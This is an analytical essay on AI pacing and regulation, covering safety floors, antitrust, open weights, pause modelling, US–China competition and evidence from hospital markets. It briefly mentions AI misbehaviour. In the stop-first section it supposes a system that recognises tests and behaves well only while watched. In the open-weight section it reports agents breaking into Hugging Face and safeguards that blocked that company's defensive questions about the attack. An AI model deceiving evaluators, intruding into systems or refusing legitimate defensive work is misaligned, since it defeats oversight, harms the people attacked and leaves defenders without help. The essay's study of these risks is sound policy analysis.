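A government cannot require a safe result if nobody knows how to measure one. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, accepts much of this objection. Nuclear plant operators regularly carry out extensive risk assessments, but AI risk management is "still in its infancy" and could take decades to mature. A standard written too early could slow useful work and force companies to spend money on the wrong precautions.

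Karnofsky, who later joined Anthropic, suggests developing safety practices the way software companies develop products. A company adopts a rough rule, such as a promise to add a safeguard if a model gains a particular ability, then finds its faults and improves it. Governments should encourage frequent revision and not expect polished standards at the start. Anthropic's changes to its policy give this approach some support, but they also show the weakness of leaving revision to the developer, which can loosen a rule because it is faulty or because it has become expensive.

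Disclosure rules avoid part of the problem, because a company can report an accident without knowing how to calculate the chance of the next one. The reports could also help regulators write better standards later, but only if the early accidents are small enough to learn from.

A regulator can also set standards for narrower results that it can measure, such as whether skilled attackers can steal a model's parameters when asked to try. If the regulator regularly changed its tests and kept some of the changes secret, developers would find it harder to neglect whatever the tests left out.

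A speed limit needs even less knowledge about safety. An inspector with access to a company's records can check whether it waited 60 days. But the law would have to define a "significantly more capable" model, and a developer might split one large advance into several small ones to stay below the threshold. The regulator could prevent this by measuring each model against the last one that had completed a waiting period.

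Tests that cannot detect danger cannot establish safety either, so poor measurement is not by itself a reason to prefer no rules. Most safety floors let a developer go ahead until someone finds a violation, which leaves the public bearing the risk of whatever the tests miss. That is reasonable if the likely mistakes are small and the damage can be repaired. If the first serious mistake could do permanent damage, there is reason to make the developer show that a model will be safe before training begins, which is much closer to licensing.

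## Do safety rules protect large developers from smaller rivals?

Anthropic and OpenAI have asked for rules that would make their own work slower and more expensive. The same rules could hurt smaller rivals more, and some critics think the companies intend this. Economists call it regulatory capture when regulation ends up serving the companies it is supposed to control. Critics on the right and the left made this charge after Amodei proposed pacing in September 2026. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* quotes Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, one of the two agencies that enforce US competition law. He said that regulation combined with an antitrust exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging".

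### The cartel charge

Complying with a safety law takes lawyers, testers and security staff, and much of the cost is the same for a company of any size. Suppose a law costs every developer $20 million a year. That is about six hours of revenue for a developer that takes in $30 billion a year, but 40 per cent of annual revenue for one that takes in $50 million. Outside evaluators could cost far more. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* puts Anthropic's contract with the consulting firm Accenture at $1 billion over five years. That averages $200 million a year, which is less than 1 per cent of the larger company's annual revenue and four times the smaller one's.

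Waiting for an assessment is also expensive. *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, by Amuse on X, describes a hypothetical city where only three firms may inspect bridges and each appointment takes nine months. If AI assessors were that scarce, a start-up spending $5 million a month would spend $45 million before it could sell anything, while a large developer would keep selling its existing models.

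Beyond the objection about compliance costs, The American Conservative argues that pacing would let the leading developers cut their enormous spending on training without fear of a more aggressive rival overtaking them. Embedded evaluators would help enforce a pact to slow down, because a cartel has to catch members who cheat. American railway cartels once lobbied for a law that made them publish their rates, which stopped members from secretly offering discounts. Transparency at AI companies could likewise expose a developer that broke the pact.

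Karpf (2026), writing from the left in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that Amodei is sincere but argues that all his proposals benefit Anthropic. Karpf expects evaluators who sit beside Anthropic's staff for a fifth of the pay to eventually apply for jobs there. He says bank supervisors do better because the government requires them and can impose heavy fines. He therefore wants stronger public enforcement, whereas The American Conservative opposes the new rules. A powerful agency would reduce the risk of evaluators becoming too friendly with Anthropic, but it could increase the costs that keep newcomers out.

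### Who would pay, and who would gain

Lawmakers can exempt small companies, as California does with its $500 million revenue threshold. The FRONTIER Act, a federal bill introduced in July 2026, has several tiers, according to Amuse on X. Large developers would publish a safety framework and undergo yearly audits. Only companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would need licensed assessors to judge continuously whether the framework was good enough. A government office would check each year that there were enough assessors. The bill may change. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that one of its two sponsors is reworking it and may go ahead without the other.

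A threshold moves the burden to companies that are growing. Suppose a developer keeps 10 per cent of its revenue as profit. Just below a threshold of $500 million in revenue, it earns about $50 million. If crossing the threshold costs it $20 million a year, it needs revenue of $700 million to earn as much again. French companies near 50 employees faced a similar incentive to stay small, and many stopped growing. Phasing in the duties would weaken that incentive.

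A limit on the speed of AI development is likely to preserve the leaders' position if it slows every developer equally. If it slows only the developers of the most capable models, their followers can catch up, though they would also have to wait before pulling ahead. Leaders who ask for a limit that applies only to the most capable models are giving up some of their advantage.

Developers may also want a common rule because, as the race models suggest, none of them can safely slow down alone. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reports that senior employees of several developers signed a statement in July acknowledging "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". They asked the government to support a global effort to slow automated AI development. Employees who own shares could profit from a slowdown, so the statement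 does not rule out a financial motive.

A rule can be good even if its supporters profit from it. Engelhard stood to make money from strict limits on car exhaust, and its catalytic converters still made the air cleaner. In Gan's model, the common rule that makes catastrophe much less likely also maximises the developers' joint profits. A price cartel maximises joint profits too, so we can't tell from the developers' profits whether a slowdown is a safety measure or a cartel. It is more useful to ask whether a newcomer that meets the standard can enter the market, whether the limit addresses a specific danger and ends once developers have dealt with it, and who chooses the assessors.

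### When the newcomer can take less care

Exemptions help newcomers partly by letting them do less safety work. Jagadeesan, Jordan and Steinhardt (2024), in *Safety vs. Performance*, studied this effect in an early theoretical model. An established company and a newcomer each train a linear regression, a simple statistical model, on their own data. Each company labels some of its training examples with the answers most useful to customers and the rest with the safest answers. The established company faces more public and legal scrutiny, so it must meet a stricter safety limit and use more safe answers.

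Even with unlimited data, the established company's model is a compromise between usefulness and safety. The newcomer faces a looser safety limit, so its compromise can be closer to what customers want, and it can outperform the established company with a finite amount of data. The newcomer needs more data if the useful and safe answers are similar, because the stricter limit then reduces the established company's performance less.

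If the established company's data are limited, the amount of data the newcomer needs first grows in proportion to the established company's data, then more slowly, and eventually stops growing. With settings based on language models, the newcomer's requirement in the middle range grows with the 0.75 power of the established company's data. If the established company gathers 16 times as much data in this range, the newcomer needs 8 times as much.

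The newcomer's advantage shrinks quickly as the two safety limits converge. Let *D* be the difference between them, and suppose the established company has unlimited data. For larger values of *D*, the amount of data the newcomer needs is proportional to *D*^−2.94, so halving *D* multiplies that amount by nearly 8. For smaller values, the exponent is −3.94, and halving *D* multiplies the amount by about 15. If the limits are identical, no finite amount of data is enough.

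A uniform minimum that sets how much safety work both companies do would therefore stop the newcomer from entering the market by offering a less safe but more useful product. An exemption for the newcomer would still allow this. The theoretical model leaves out other ways to enter, such as lower prices or a better design. It also assumes that safety makes a product less useful, which was not true of much of the work on human feedback.

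A company's size is a poor guide to how much catastrophic risk its models pose. A weapon built with help from a start-up's model could kill as many people as one built with help from Anthropic's. A start-up with billions from investors but little revenue could train a frontier model and still fall below a revenue threshold. Lawmakers could instead base the duties on what a model can do and pay small developers' compliance costs, which would keep the market open without lowering the standard. If compliance cost each company $20 million a year, covering ten companies would cost the public a modest $200 million a year.

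### What competitors may agree on

Companies that set a minimum safety standard together, rather than obeying one set by Congress, may break the Sherman Act, which forbids agreements that restrain trade. In *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, Felstead (2026) explains that courts condemn some agreements, such as price-fixing, without considering their benefits. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", which weighs the benefits to competition against the harm.

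AI Central's *The “Safety” Cartel* points out that a company that helps set a safety threshold can influence when a rival's model passes it. The table combines this concern with the analyses by Felstead and Mondaq.

| What developers do together | Legal risk | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Share reports of accidents, attacks and security flaws | Low | They exchange technical facts, not business plans |
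| Test one another's models | Low for released models, higher for unreleased ones | Early access can reveal a rival's plans |
| Write a shared safety standard | Moderate | They could design it to exclude competitors |
| Agree on release dates, training limits or a pause | High | A court could treat this as an agreement to restrict output |

OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, but only models they had already released. Felstead suggests that they may have excluded unreleased models because they feared antitrust law.

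On 18 September 2026, paying subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, which the lawsuit calls SpaceXAI. They allege that the companies agreed to slow development and so reduced the value of their subscriptions. Their main evidence, according to Huamani, is that the other companies' leaders publicly endorsed Amodei's essay on the day he published it. The subscribers accept that each company is free to slow down on its own, so they will have to show that the companies made an agreement and did not just publicly support the same idea. Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026) described the complaint in November without reporting a ruling.

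Safety may not be a defence against an antitrust claim. In a panel for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), one expert pointed to the Supreme Court's 1978 decision in the National Society of Professional Engineers case. The society had banned competitive bidding and argued that cheap engineering would endanger the public, but the Court rejected that defence. Courts could also reject it from developers who argue that competition itself makes AI dangerous.

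### The Banks–Schiff bill

Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, introduced the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) in July. It covers theft by hostile states, help with biological or cyber weapons, attacks on critical infrastructure, loss of human control, and AI that dangerously improves itself. Under the bill, companies could share information about these risks without breaking antitrust law. They could also agree to delay or limit AI training, development or release to reduce them.

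*Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies* (Office of Sen. Jim Banks, 2026) presents the bill mainly as a defence against Chinese espionage and does not mention that the bill would let companies agree on delays. Before agreeing on a delay, companies would have to tell the Justice Department's antitrust chief which risk they meant to reduce and what they would restrict. They would not need approval, and the notice would not be public.

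If someone sued, the companies would have to prove that they had acted in good faith and almost entirely for safety. The Attorney General could ask a court to stop an agreement that would probably increase the overall risk. The bill explicitly bans using the exemption for price-fixing, dividing markets or boycotts, but that ban applies only to information sharing. Companies that fixed prices as part of a slowdown would struggle to prove that they had acted almost entirely for safety, but customers who did not know about the agreement could hardly challenge it. The bill also sets no time limit on a pause.

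The Senate bill went to the Judiciary Committee, according to PolicySoup's *S. 5105 (119th)* (2026), and members of both parties sponsored a House version. Earlier in the year, senators had also secured a narrow antitrust exemption in the annual defence bill, as Gold (2026) reported in September in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*. As of early December, congressional leaders had not released the final defence bill, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, and it was unclear whether the exemption had survived.

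Many experts consider an antitrust exemption unnecessary. Jonathan Kanter, who led the Justice Department's antitrust division under President Biden, told The Verge that the law does not prohibit legitimate work on safety and security. OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said the company did not need a waiver for its safety talks with Anthropic and Google, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety*. Most of the Chamber of Commerce's experts opposed an exemption but wanted official guidance, such as letters in which the Justice Department says whether it would challenge a particular plan. Others consider an exemption dangerous. One of the Chamber's experts noted that industries have long used safety as an excuse for anticompetitive standards, and Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an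 exemption a ruse.

These assurances mostly cover sharing information and testing models, and offer much less protection to companies that agree to slow down. Guidance would not fully solve that problem. Mondaq notes that it controls only what the agencies enforce, so private customers could still sue. A public law would work better for a lasting slowdown. It would also bind developers that refused to join, and elected officials would decide its scope. An exemption is easier to defend for an emergency pause of a few weeks, when Congress could not act in time. Felstead suggests limiting any exemption for pauses to specific dangers, with a deadline and outside review.

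### Models that nobody can recall

Open-weight models are the hardest case for a safety floor. They let small companies build products without training their own model, and The American Conservative raises the possibility that they are the real target of the proposed rules. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Hugging Face could not use Anthropic's models to analyse the attack because their safeguards blocked its questions. It used GLM, a Chinese open-weight model, instead. Keeping such models off the market would take a useful tool away from defenders as well as attackers.

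The US government could force Claude Fable 5 off the market because Anthropic controlled access to it, but nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have copied it. The developer cannot monitor or fix those copies, and users can retrain them to remove the safeguards. Minimum safety rules that depend on monitoring and accident reports will therefore miss much of the danger.

A regulator could require developers to test a model before release as an attacker would, with the safeguards removed. If the altered model gave serious help with a biological weapon, the safety rules would in effect ban the developer from releasing the model's weights. The developer could still sell access through its own servers, but other companies could not run or modify the model on their own.

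Such a ban would achieve less if an equally capable Chinese model were already free to download, and it might send customers to the Chinese developer. But if the regulator let every developer match the most dangerous model already available, one careless release would lower the standard for all. As a compromise, the regulator could delay the release of the weights when defenders can reduce the danger quickly. A few months might be enough to fix software flaws that the model could exploit, but not to prepare for a new biological weapon.

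The regulator could also place duties on companies that host open-weight models for customers who lack the hardware to run them. A host can watch for misuse and cut off a customer, but an attacker with its own chips could still download the model and run it unobserved.

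## What would tight restriction gain, and what would it cost?

Advocates of tight restriction fear that when an AI system far more capable than people first fails seriously, nobody will be able to recall it, just as nobody can recall an open-weight model. They want governments to stop or slow development before anyone builds such a system, and to lift the limits only when developers can show that the next system will be safe.

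### The case for stopping first

The case for restriction is that a safety floor requires developers to take effective precautions or pass tests that detect danger, and neither the precautions nor the tests exist yet for superintelligence. A system cleverer than its testers might recognise a test and behave well until it was over, so a developer could meet every requirement and still lose control. Stricter requirements would not help, because nobody knows what they should be. The 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence* would therefore keep its prohibition until scientists broadly agree that developers can build such a system safely.

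*How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals the AI Futures Project published in August 2026, compares AI with aviation. American regulators allow an aircraft at most one chance in a billion of catastrophic failure per hour of flight. The group suggests limiting each AI company to a 1 per cent chance of an existential catastrophe per month. It calls that limit enormously high but thinks companies might still find it extremely difficult to meet.

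Proposals for restriction differ in how much they would stop. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares want countries to enforce a worldwide ban on advanced AI, the computing infrastructure behind it and research into better algorithms. Bostrom (2026) writes in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that they propose a treaty with no time limit, though they seem to favour building superintelligence eventually. A ban on research would be hard to enforce in the United States, where the First Amendment protects scientific publication.

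Licensing would let some development continue. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes rules that depend on how much computing power a developer uses. Regulators would assess risks and give approval in advance, and data centres would report how customers used them. An international agency, modelled on the one that inspects nuclear plants, would certify each country's rules. Countries without certification could not import advanced chips.

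*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) summarises the AI Futures Project's Plan A, which combines a treaty with a long pause. Under the plan, the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence, pause in 2035 when AI matches top human experts, and resume in 2040. Inspectors count chips and audit data centres, and developers train models only in audited facilities.

### Six ways to slow a developer

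*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) compares six rules a government could impose. It models a single developer under the same assumptions as Gan's racing model: 18 months at full speed, a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe, and half of compute spent on capability research, with 5 per cent on safety research. Total compute doubles every six months.

Using a powerful model creates danger every month, and each advance to a stronger model creates more. Safety research reduces the danger from both. In the main scenario, a month of safety research at the usual level removes 8.3 per cent of all later danger. Gan derived that figure from the AI Futures Project's guess that good regulation could lower the risk from 75 to 40 per cent. Nobody has measured it, so Gan also tried other values.

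Five of the rules delay the developer by up to 12 months, about as long as the AI Futures Project thinks China would need to catch up if American development halted. The safety floor causes no delay. The table shows how many percentage points each rule takes off the chance of catastrophe, and a minus sign means the rule increases it. The last column is a simple average of four cases, in which safety research is 0.25, 0.5, 1 and 1.5 times as productive as in the main scenario.

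| Rule | What the developer must do | Main scenario | Safety research a quarter as productive | Average of four cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed compute shares | Spend 25% on safety and 67% on customers, leaving 8% for capability research | 58.6 | 15.3 | 44.2 |
| Pause with safety work | Stop capability research for a year and use its compute for safety | 54.8 | 20.8 | 44.0 |
| Safety floor | Move compute from customers to safety, with no limit on capability research | 29.1 | 7.4 | 23.1 |
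| Pause without safety work | Use all compute for customers for a year | 12.3 | 6.4 | 10.9 |
| Risk ceiling | Slow down whenever the monthly danger reaches a limit | 10.5 | −24.5 | 6.3 |
| Research lag | Use only older models to help with research | 6.8 | −12.1 | 2.2 |

Fixed compute shares and a pause with safety work reduce the risk by almost the same amount on average. The pause does better if safety research is weak, and fixed shares do better if it is strong. Both reduced the risk in all ten versions of the safety technology that Gan tried, so either is a reasonable choice for a regulator who doesn't know how productive safety research will be. But if safety research produced nothing, fixed shares would raise the risk by about 5 points, because people would live with each dangerous model for longer.

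A risk ceiling limits danger directly, but it takes effect late. A developer working at full speed reaches the limit only after 13 months, when its model is already dangerous. If safety research is weak, the developer then spends a long time just below the limit. A risk of 4.9 per cent a month, Gan's ceiling for the whole industry, adds up to a 77 per cent chance of catastrophe over 30 months. The ceiling would also delay development by 25 months if safety research were half as productive as assumed, and by 52 months if it were a quarter as productive.

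The AI Futures Project nevertheless considers a well-run risk ceiling the best of its options. It argues that time is most valuable late in the takeoff period, when smarter AI systems can help with safety research. A ceiling also rewards a developer for any precaution that works, such as using a safer but less efficient algorithm.

Gan's results support this view if stronger models make safety research much more productive. When that productivity triples over the takeoff period, the ceiling lowers the risk by 65 points, compared with 63 for fixed shares. But when safety research is weak, the ceiling raises the risk by 24 points, so the possible loss is much larger than the 2-point gain. A regulator would need good evidence about safety research before choosing the ceiling.

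Gan also tests whether any rule could keep the danger below the ceiling without delaying development by more than a year. Without safety research, the final model would be about 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling allows, so researchers would have to halve the danger almost six times. Each halving would take 2.9 months even if safety research received all the compute. If safety research were less than 57 per cent as productive as assumed, no rule could meet both limits.

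Under one policy, the developer uses all its compute for safety research for a year, then follows its original development path a year late. By then it has four times as much compute, so capability research needs only an eighth of the total, and safety research gets the rest. The policy works if productivity is at least 69 per cent of the assumed level. The chance of catastrophe is at most 8 per cent. Customers get nothing for 30 months, so they lose 13 per cent of the value they would have received over five years.

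### What a year of delay costs

Restriction also delays any help AI could give people who are ill or old. Bostrom points out that about 170,000 people die every day and that superintelligence might prevent many of those deaths. He compares building it to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal.

In his simplest calculation, the average person has 40 years left without superintelligence. With it, medicine could keep everyone's risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, giving a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If building superintelligence immediately has a chance *x* of killing everyone, the average person can expect (1 − *x*) × 1,400 more years. That is more than 40 if *x* is below about 97 per cent.

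At a risk of 97 per cent, the average is 42 years, but everyone would almost certainly die at once. The calculation also compares building superintelligence now with never building it, and counts only people already alive. Bostrom acknowledges very long delays could be justified if future generations count. Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, calls the case for acceleration abhorrent in present circumstances.

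The comparison is less extreme for a one-year delay. If people die at a constant rate and have 40 years left on average, 2.5 per cent of them die each year. A year's delay is then worthwhile for people alive today if it raises the chance of success by at least 2.5 per cent of its current value. If the risk of catastrophe is 20 per cent, it must fall by two percentage points. If the risk is 75 per cent, a fall of about 0.6 points is enough. If the risk is below about 2.5 per cent, even eliminating it would not justify the delay.

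Those figures may overstate the harm from tight restriction. About 170,000 people die each day, or about 62 million a year, which is 0.75 per cent of the world's population. Using that death rate would make the required improvement less than a third as large.

In Gan's main scenario, a one-year pause with safety work lowers the risk from 75 to 20 per cent, which easily passes this test. If the risk at full speed were only 5 per cent and everything else stayed the same, the pause would lower it to about 0.8 per cent, which would still justify the delay. The case for a short pause therefore depends more on whether safety research works than on how high the risk is.

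An indefinite ban is harder to justify on these terms, because each extra year usually adds less safety while people continue to die. Bostrom found that the best delay was typically less than ten years, unless the initial risk was very high and safety improved slowly. In many cases, he favours moving quickly until developers can build AGI, then pausing briefly before fully deploying it. In Gan's model, it was usually better to pause at the start. A later pause was clearly better only when stronger models made safety research three times as productive and half of what researchers had learned earlier became useless. Even then, starting the pause nine months later lowered the risk by only another 3 points.

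Economic gains seem to matter less than medical ones. Bostrom summarises work by the economist Charles Jones (2024), who asked how long society should use an AI that speeds up growth but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction. The answer depends heavily on how quickly extra income loses its value as people get richer. If AI also lowers death rates, people should accept much more risk.

In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) found that humanity might reasonably accept a risk of a few per cent, but that selfish people who valued their own survival would accept more. A company leader's willingness to take a risk is therefore poor evidence that the public should take it.

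### Computing power that piles up

Developers can keep buying chips during a pause. If their compute doubles every six months, they have four times as much after a year and can develop the next models faster when they resume. In Gan's model, a 12-month pause at the start delays the end of the takeoff period by only about five months.

This catching up can reduce the danger, because developers spend less time at each level of capability. Even if safety researchers learn nothing during the pause, the chance of catastrophe falls by almost 5 percentage points. A pause that starts after about month 13 increases the danger, because it keeps a dangerous model in use for longer.

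The favourable result depends on Gan's assumption that advancing by a given amount is equally dangerous at any speed. If evaluators and governments could not keep up with rapid progress, the rush after a pause could be the most dangerous period. At the same rate of growth, compute would increase about a thousandfold during a five-year pause like the one in Plan A. The AI Futures Project worries that AI would then advance extremely fast if the agreement collapsed. A government could reduce the danger by limiting chip purchases as well as training.

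### The withdrawal of Fable and Mythos

The United States began operating something close to a licensing system in June 2026, without a law creating one. President Trump signed an executive order on 2 June that asked developers to give the government early access to their most capable models. Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) reports that the order asked for 30 days, down from 90 in an earlier draft, and had the National Security Agency decide which models it covered.

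Lawfare reports that the White House cancelled an earlier signing ceremony hours before it was due to start, reportedly after calls from David Sacks and other technology leaders. One concern about the draft was that voluntary reviews could turn into licensing. The final order explicitly ruled out a licensing requirement.

On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to stop Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The ban covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees, according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic then shut off both models for all customers to make sure it complied, as Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports.

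Two weeks later, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners at the government's request. OpenAI said this kind of process should not become the long-term default, according to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026). The government approved a wider release on 8 July.

By then, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had withdrawn the controls on Anthropic's models, announcing that the company no longer needed a licence to export them (Fox Business, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, 2026). Anthropic said in a notice quoted by Willison (2026) that it would begin restoring access on 1 July.

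The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) called the result a "de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime". The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) reached a similar conclusion from the left. OpenAI had technically agreed to a request, but it had just seen the government force a rival's models off the market. Just Security had argued that courts would quickly block a mandatory system with no basis in law. The government avoided that problem by using its existing export powers against Anthropic and making an informal request to OpenAI.

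The delays were short, about 19 days for Anthropic's customers and 12 for most of OpenAI's. The lack of public rules may do more harm. In August the administration reportedly completed its framework for reviewing new models but refused to publish it. The Center for American Progress warns that officials could secretly give only one political party early access to a model, or hold back one company's model to help a competitor. The James Madison Institute warns that a government could demand concessions, including limits on speech, before allowing a release.

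Groups ranging from Public Citizen to Americans for Prosperity argued in a letter from Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) that a framework shared only with the largest companies would put small and open-source developers at a disadvantage.

Many critics object more to how the government used its power than to the power itself. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the system the worst version of licensing because it was arbitrary and applied after release, but accepts that a government should be able to block unsafe models. The Center for American Progress would allow temporary restrictions if officials had to disclose them and companies could challenge them in court.

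Another reason to prefer fixed compute shares to a risk ceiling is that they are harder to abuse. The AI Futures Project points out that a compute limit can apply equally to every frontier developer, while an assessor could disguise a grudge against one company as a judgement about risk.

The June episode provides little evidence about whether a government can slow development, because the controls restricted who could use the models but did not forbid Anthropic from training their successors.

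### How long could the United States pause alone?

Opponents of restriction argue that American limits would help China. RANE says the June measures threatened to slow American innovation and give Chinese rivals a victory. Alberto reports that in September Trump rejected Amodei's call for pacing on similar grounds, saying "whoever wins AI wins".

A halted leader can stay ahead for longer than its current lead suggests, because the follower runs out of things to copy. In Gan's model of two countries, the follower advances through its own research, at speed *a*, and by copying a fraction δ of the gap *G* each month. If the leader stops, the follower catches up after

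*T* = ln(1 + *u*)/δ months, where *u* = δ*G*/*a*.

The ratio *u* is the follower's progress from copying divided by its progress from research. A follower that was keeping pace six months behind would need 12 months to catch up if copying provided 80 per cent of its progress (a *u* of about 3.9), but only six months if it did no copying.

Epoch AI estimates that China lags the United States by an average of seven months. By the same formula, American developers could pause for about 14 months before losing their lead if Chinese developers depend on copying to that extent, or seven months if they don't copy at all. A pause that used the whole lead would leave the United States no time to respond to a surprise.

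Gan calculated the chance of catastrophe in either country if China continued at full speed while the United States followed different rules. The results depend on whether the first country to finish the takeoff period can end the danger from the other's AI, for example by disabling it.

| American rule | Chance of catastrophe if the first to finish ends the danger | Chance of catastrophe if both countries continue to the end |
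|---|---|---|
| No limit | 80% | 99% |
| 12-month pause with safety work | 29% | 94% |
| Fixed compute shares, with 5% for capability research | 41% | 86% |
| Safety floor | 57% | 99% |
| Research lag | 87% | 97% |
| Risk ceiling | 97% | 99% |

A careful American pause is very valuable if the winner can end the danger. Otherwise, it achieves little under Gan's assumptions that China's safety research is only half as productive and that its developers eventually reach the same dangerous capabilities. Someone who doubts that one country could neutralise the other's AI should therefore put much more weight on an international agreement than on restraint by the United States alone.

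Chip controls can lengthen the possible pause by slowing the follower's own research. In Gan's model, slowing that research by a quarter extends the catch-up time from 12 months to 13.5. Moonshot expects its research to slow by about half without overseas computing power. If every Chinese developer's research slowed by half, the catch-up time would be about 16 months under the simpler formula.

Protecting American models from theft and distillation could help more than modest chip controls. Halving the rate of copying extends the catch-up time to almost 15 months. The AI Futures Project says slower American progress would itself slow China, because Chinese developers would have less capable models to learn from. It also says American companies can't yet keep out state hackers, so if they raced to build a superhuman model, China could steal it soon afterwards.

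### Pausing together

If both countries pause, neither falls behind the other, so the pause can last longer. In Gan's model, a 24-month joint pause with safety work lowers the chance of catastrophe to 7 per cent if the first country to finish can end the danger. If both countries go on to finish after the pause, the chance is still 79 per cent, so a treaty would also have to govern what happens after the pause.

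Each country also has to believe that it would catch the other cheating. Gan uses invented values in which each country gets 2.5 if both comply and 1 if both race. A country that secretly advances gets 3.2 if its rival doesn't find out in time, but if the rival does, both race and get 1. With these values, cheating stops being attractive when the chance of discovery is at least 32 per cent.

That standard gets harder to meet over time because compute keeps growing during the pause, so a secret programme could catch up faster. The time available to discover it falls from 12 months at the start to 8.6 after one year and 5.7 after two, so inspectors have to work faster and at greater cost. In Gan's example, monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth after about 19 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to almost 32 months, and requiring both countries to do equally good safety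 research extends it to 25.

Chip controls have mixed effects on such a treaty. A follower with as much compute as the leader could catch up in 4.4 months, too quickly for the agreement to work at Gan's original monitoring cost. Controls that preserve the American advantage therefore leave more time to catch cheating. But China already describes American pacing as an attempt to hold it back, so tighter controls could make it less willing to sign.

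In autumn 2026, the United States and China agreed to far less than a joint pause. Axios reported that after a summit in September, the United States announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents. After Presidents Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November, Trump said they agreed on the need for some joint guardrails, but he gave no details. According to VOA, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, although no written statement included this. None of these announcements limited AI development or provided for inspections.

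The philosopher Toby Ord thinks a broader agreement is more likely than it now appears. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, he argues that people must currently extrapolate to see why advanced AI could be dangerous, but that later systems will make the threat visible. His argument depends on gradual progress, because if AI improves suddenly, governments may not have time to negotiate between the first clear warning and the danger.

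### Does a safety floor avoid the problem?

In Gan's two-country model, a safety floor that takes compute from customers and leaves capability research alone doesn't reduce the American lead. China would need as long to catch up with a halted United States as it would in an unrestricted race. The risk still falls from 80 to 57 per cent if the first to finish can end the danger. However, Gan assumes that compute grows at the same rate whatever developers earn. If they sold less to customers and so could buy fewer chips, the lead would shrink.

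A floor with waiting periods would use up some of the lead. In the earlier example, Amodei's proposed 60-day wait delayed the next model by 30 days when AI doubled the pace of research and by 54 days when it multiplied the pace by ten. Seven to twelve such delays would add up to a year. The United States could therefore require several waits and still keep its lead, provided that China did not speed up and American developers did not also have to stop for other reasons.

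An American safety floor would not make Chinese models safer unless China adopted similar rules. The United States could require foreign developers to meet the floor before selling in its market, as the European Union does, but that would not cover models they used only at home. If both countries continue to the end, Gan's safety floor leaves the chance of catastrophe at 99 per cent, the same as with no rule.

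## What happened in other industries that compete under safety rules?

Most estimates for safety floors and pauses come from models whose assumptions nobody can yet test. Hospitals, garages, laboratories, airlines and drug companies have worked under different mixes of competition and regulation for decades, so economists have been able to measure the results.

### English hospitals

The National Health Service (NHS), which treats patients free of charge, has made English hospitals compete in two ways. Under the "internal market" of the 1990s, public purchasers bought treatment in bulk, and hospitals competed for their contracts on price as well as quality. After 2006, patients chose their hospital for planned treatment and the government paid a fixed price for each procedure, so hospitals could no longer attract patients by charging less.

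In *Competition and Quality* (2003), Propper, Burgess and Gossage studied deaths from heart attacks between 1991 and 1999, measuring competition by the number of hospitals within 30 minutes' drive. Death rates were higher where competition was stronger, and the gap was widest around 1995, when the government was promoting competition hardest. Over the whole period, the higher death rates associated with competition more than offset the improvement from new medical technology.

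Propper and colleagues reported in the published version that competition also shortened waiting times. Purchasers could easily see how long patients waited, but they could not compare death rates, which were not public until 1999. Hospitals apparently moved money from what purchasers could not see to what they could see. Another study by Propper, using data from 1995 to 1998, found the same pattern but a small effect.

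The second market had the opposite result. In *Does Hospital Competition Save Lives?*, Cooper, Gibbons and colleagues (2011) tested whether deaths within 30 days of a heart attack fell faster after mid-2006 in places where patients had more hospitals to choose from. In places one standard deviation higher on their index of competition, the death rate fell by an extra 0.31 percentage points a year. The average rate was 13.8 per cent, so after two and a half years the difference would be about one in eighteen of these deaths.

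Propper and two other economists similarly found that heart-attack survival was 2.3 percentage points higher at the hospitals facing the most competition than at those facing the least, according to the American Economic Association's *When hospitals compete, do patients win?* (2016). The hospitals facing more competition did not spend noticeably more. The economists valued the lives saved at about $479 million a year.

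| | 1990s | After 2006 |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the hospital | Public purchasers | Patients, advised by their doctors |
| What hospitals competed on | Price and quality | Quality |
| Information about quality | Very little | Waiting times and other measures online |
| Heart-attack deaths where competition was stronger | Higher | Fell faster |

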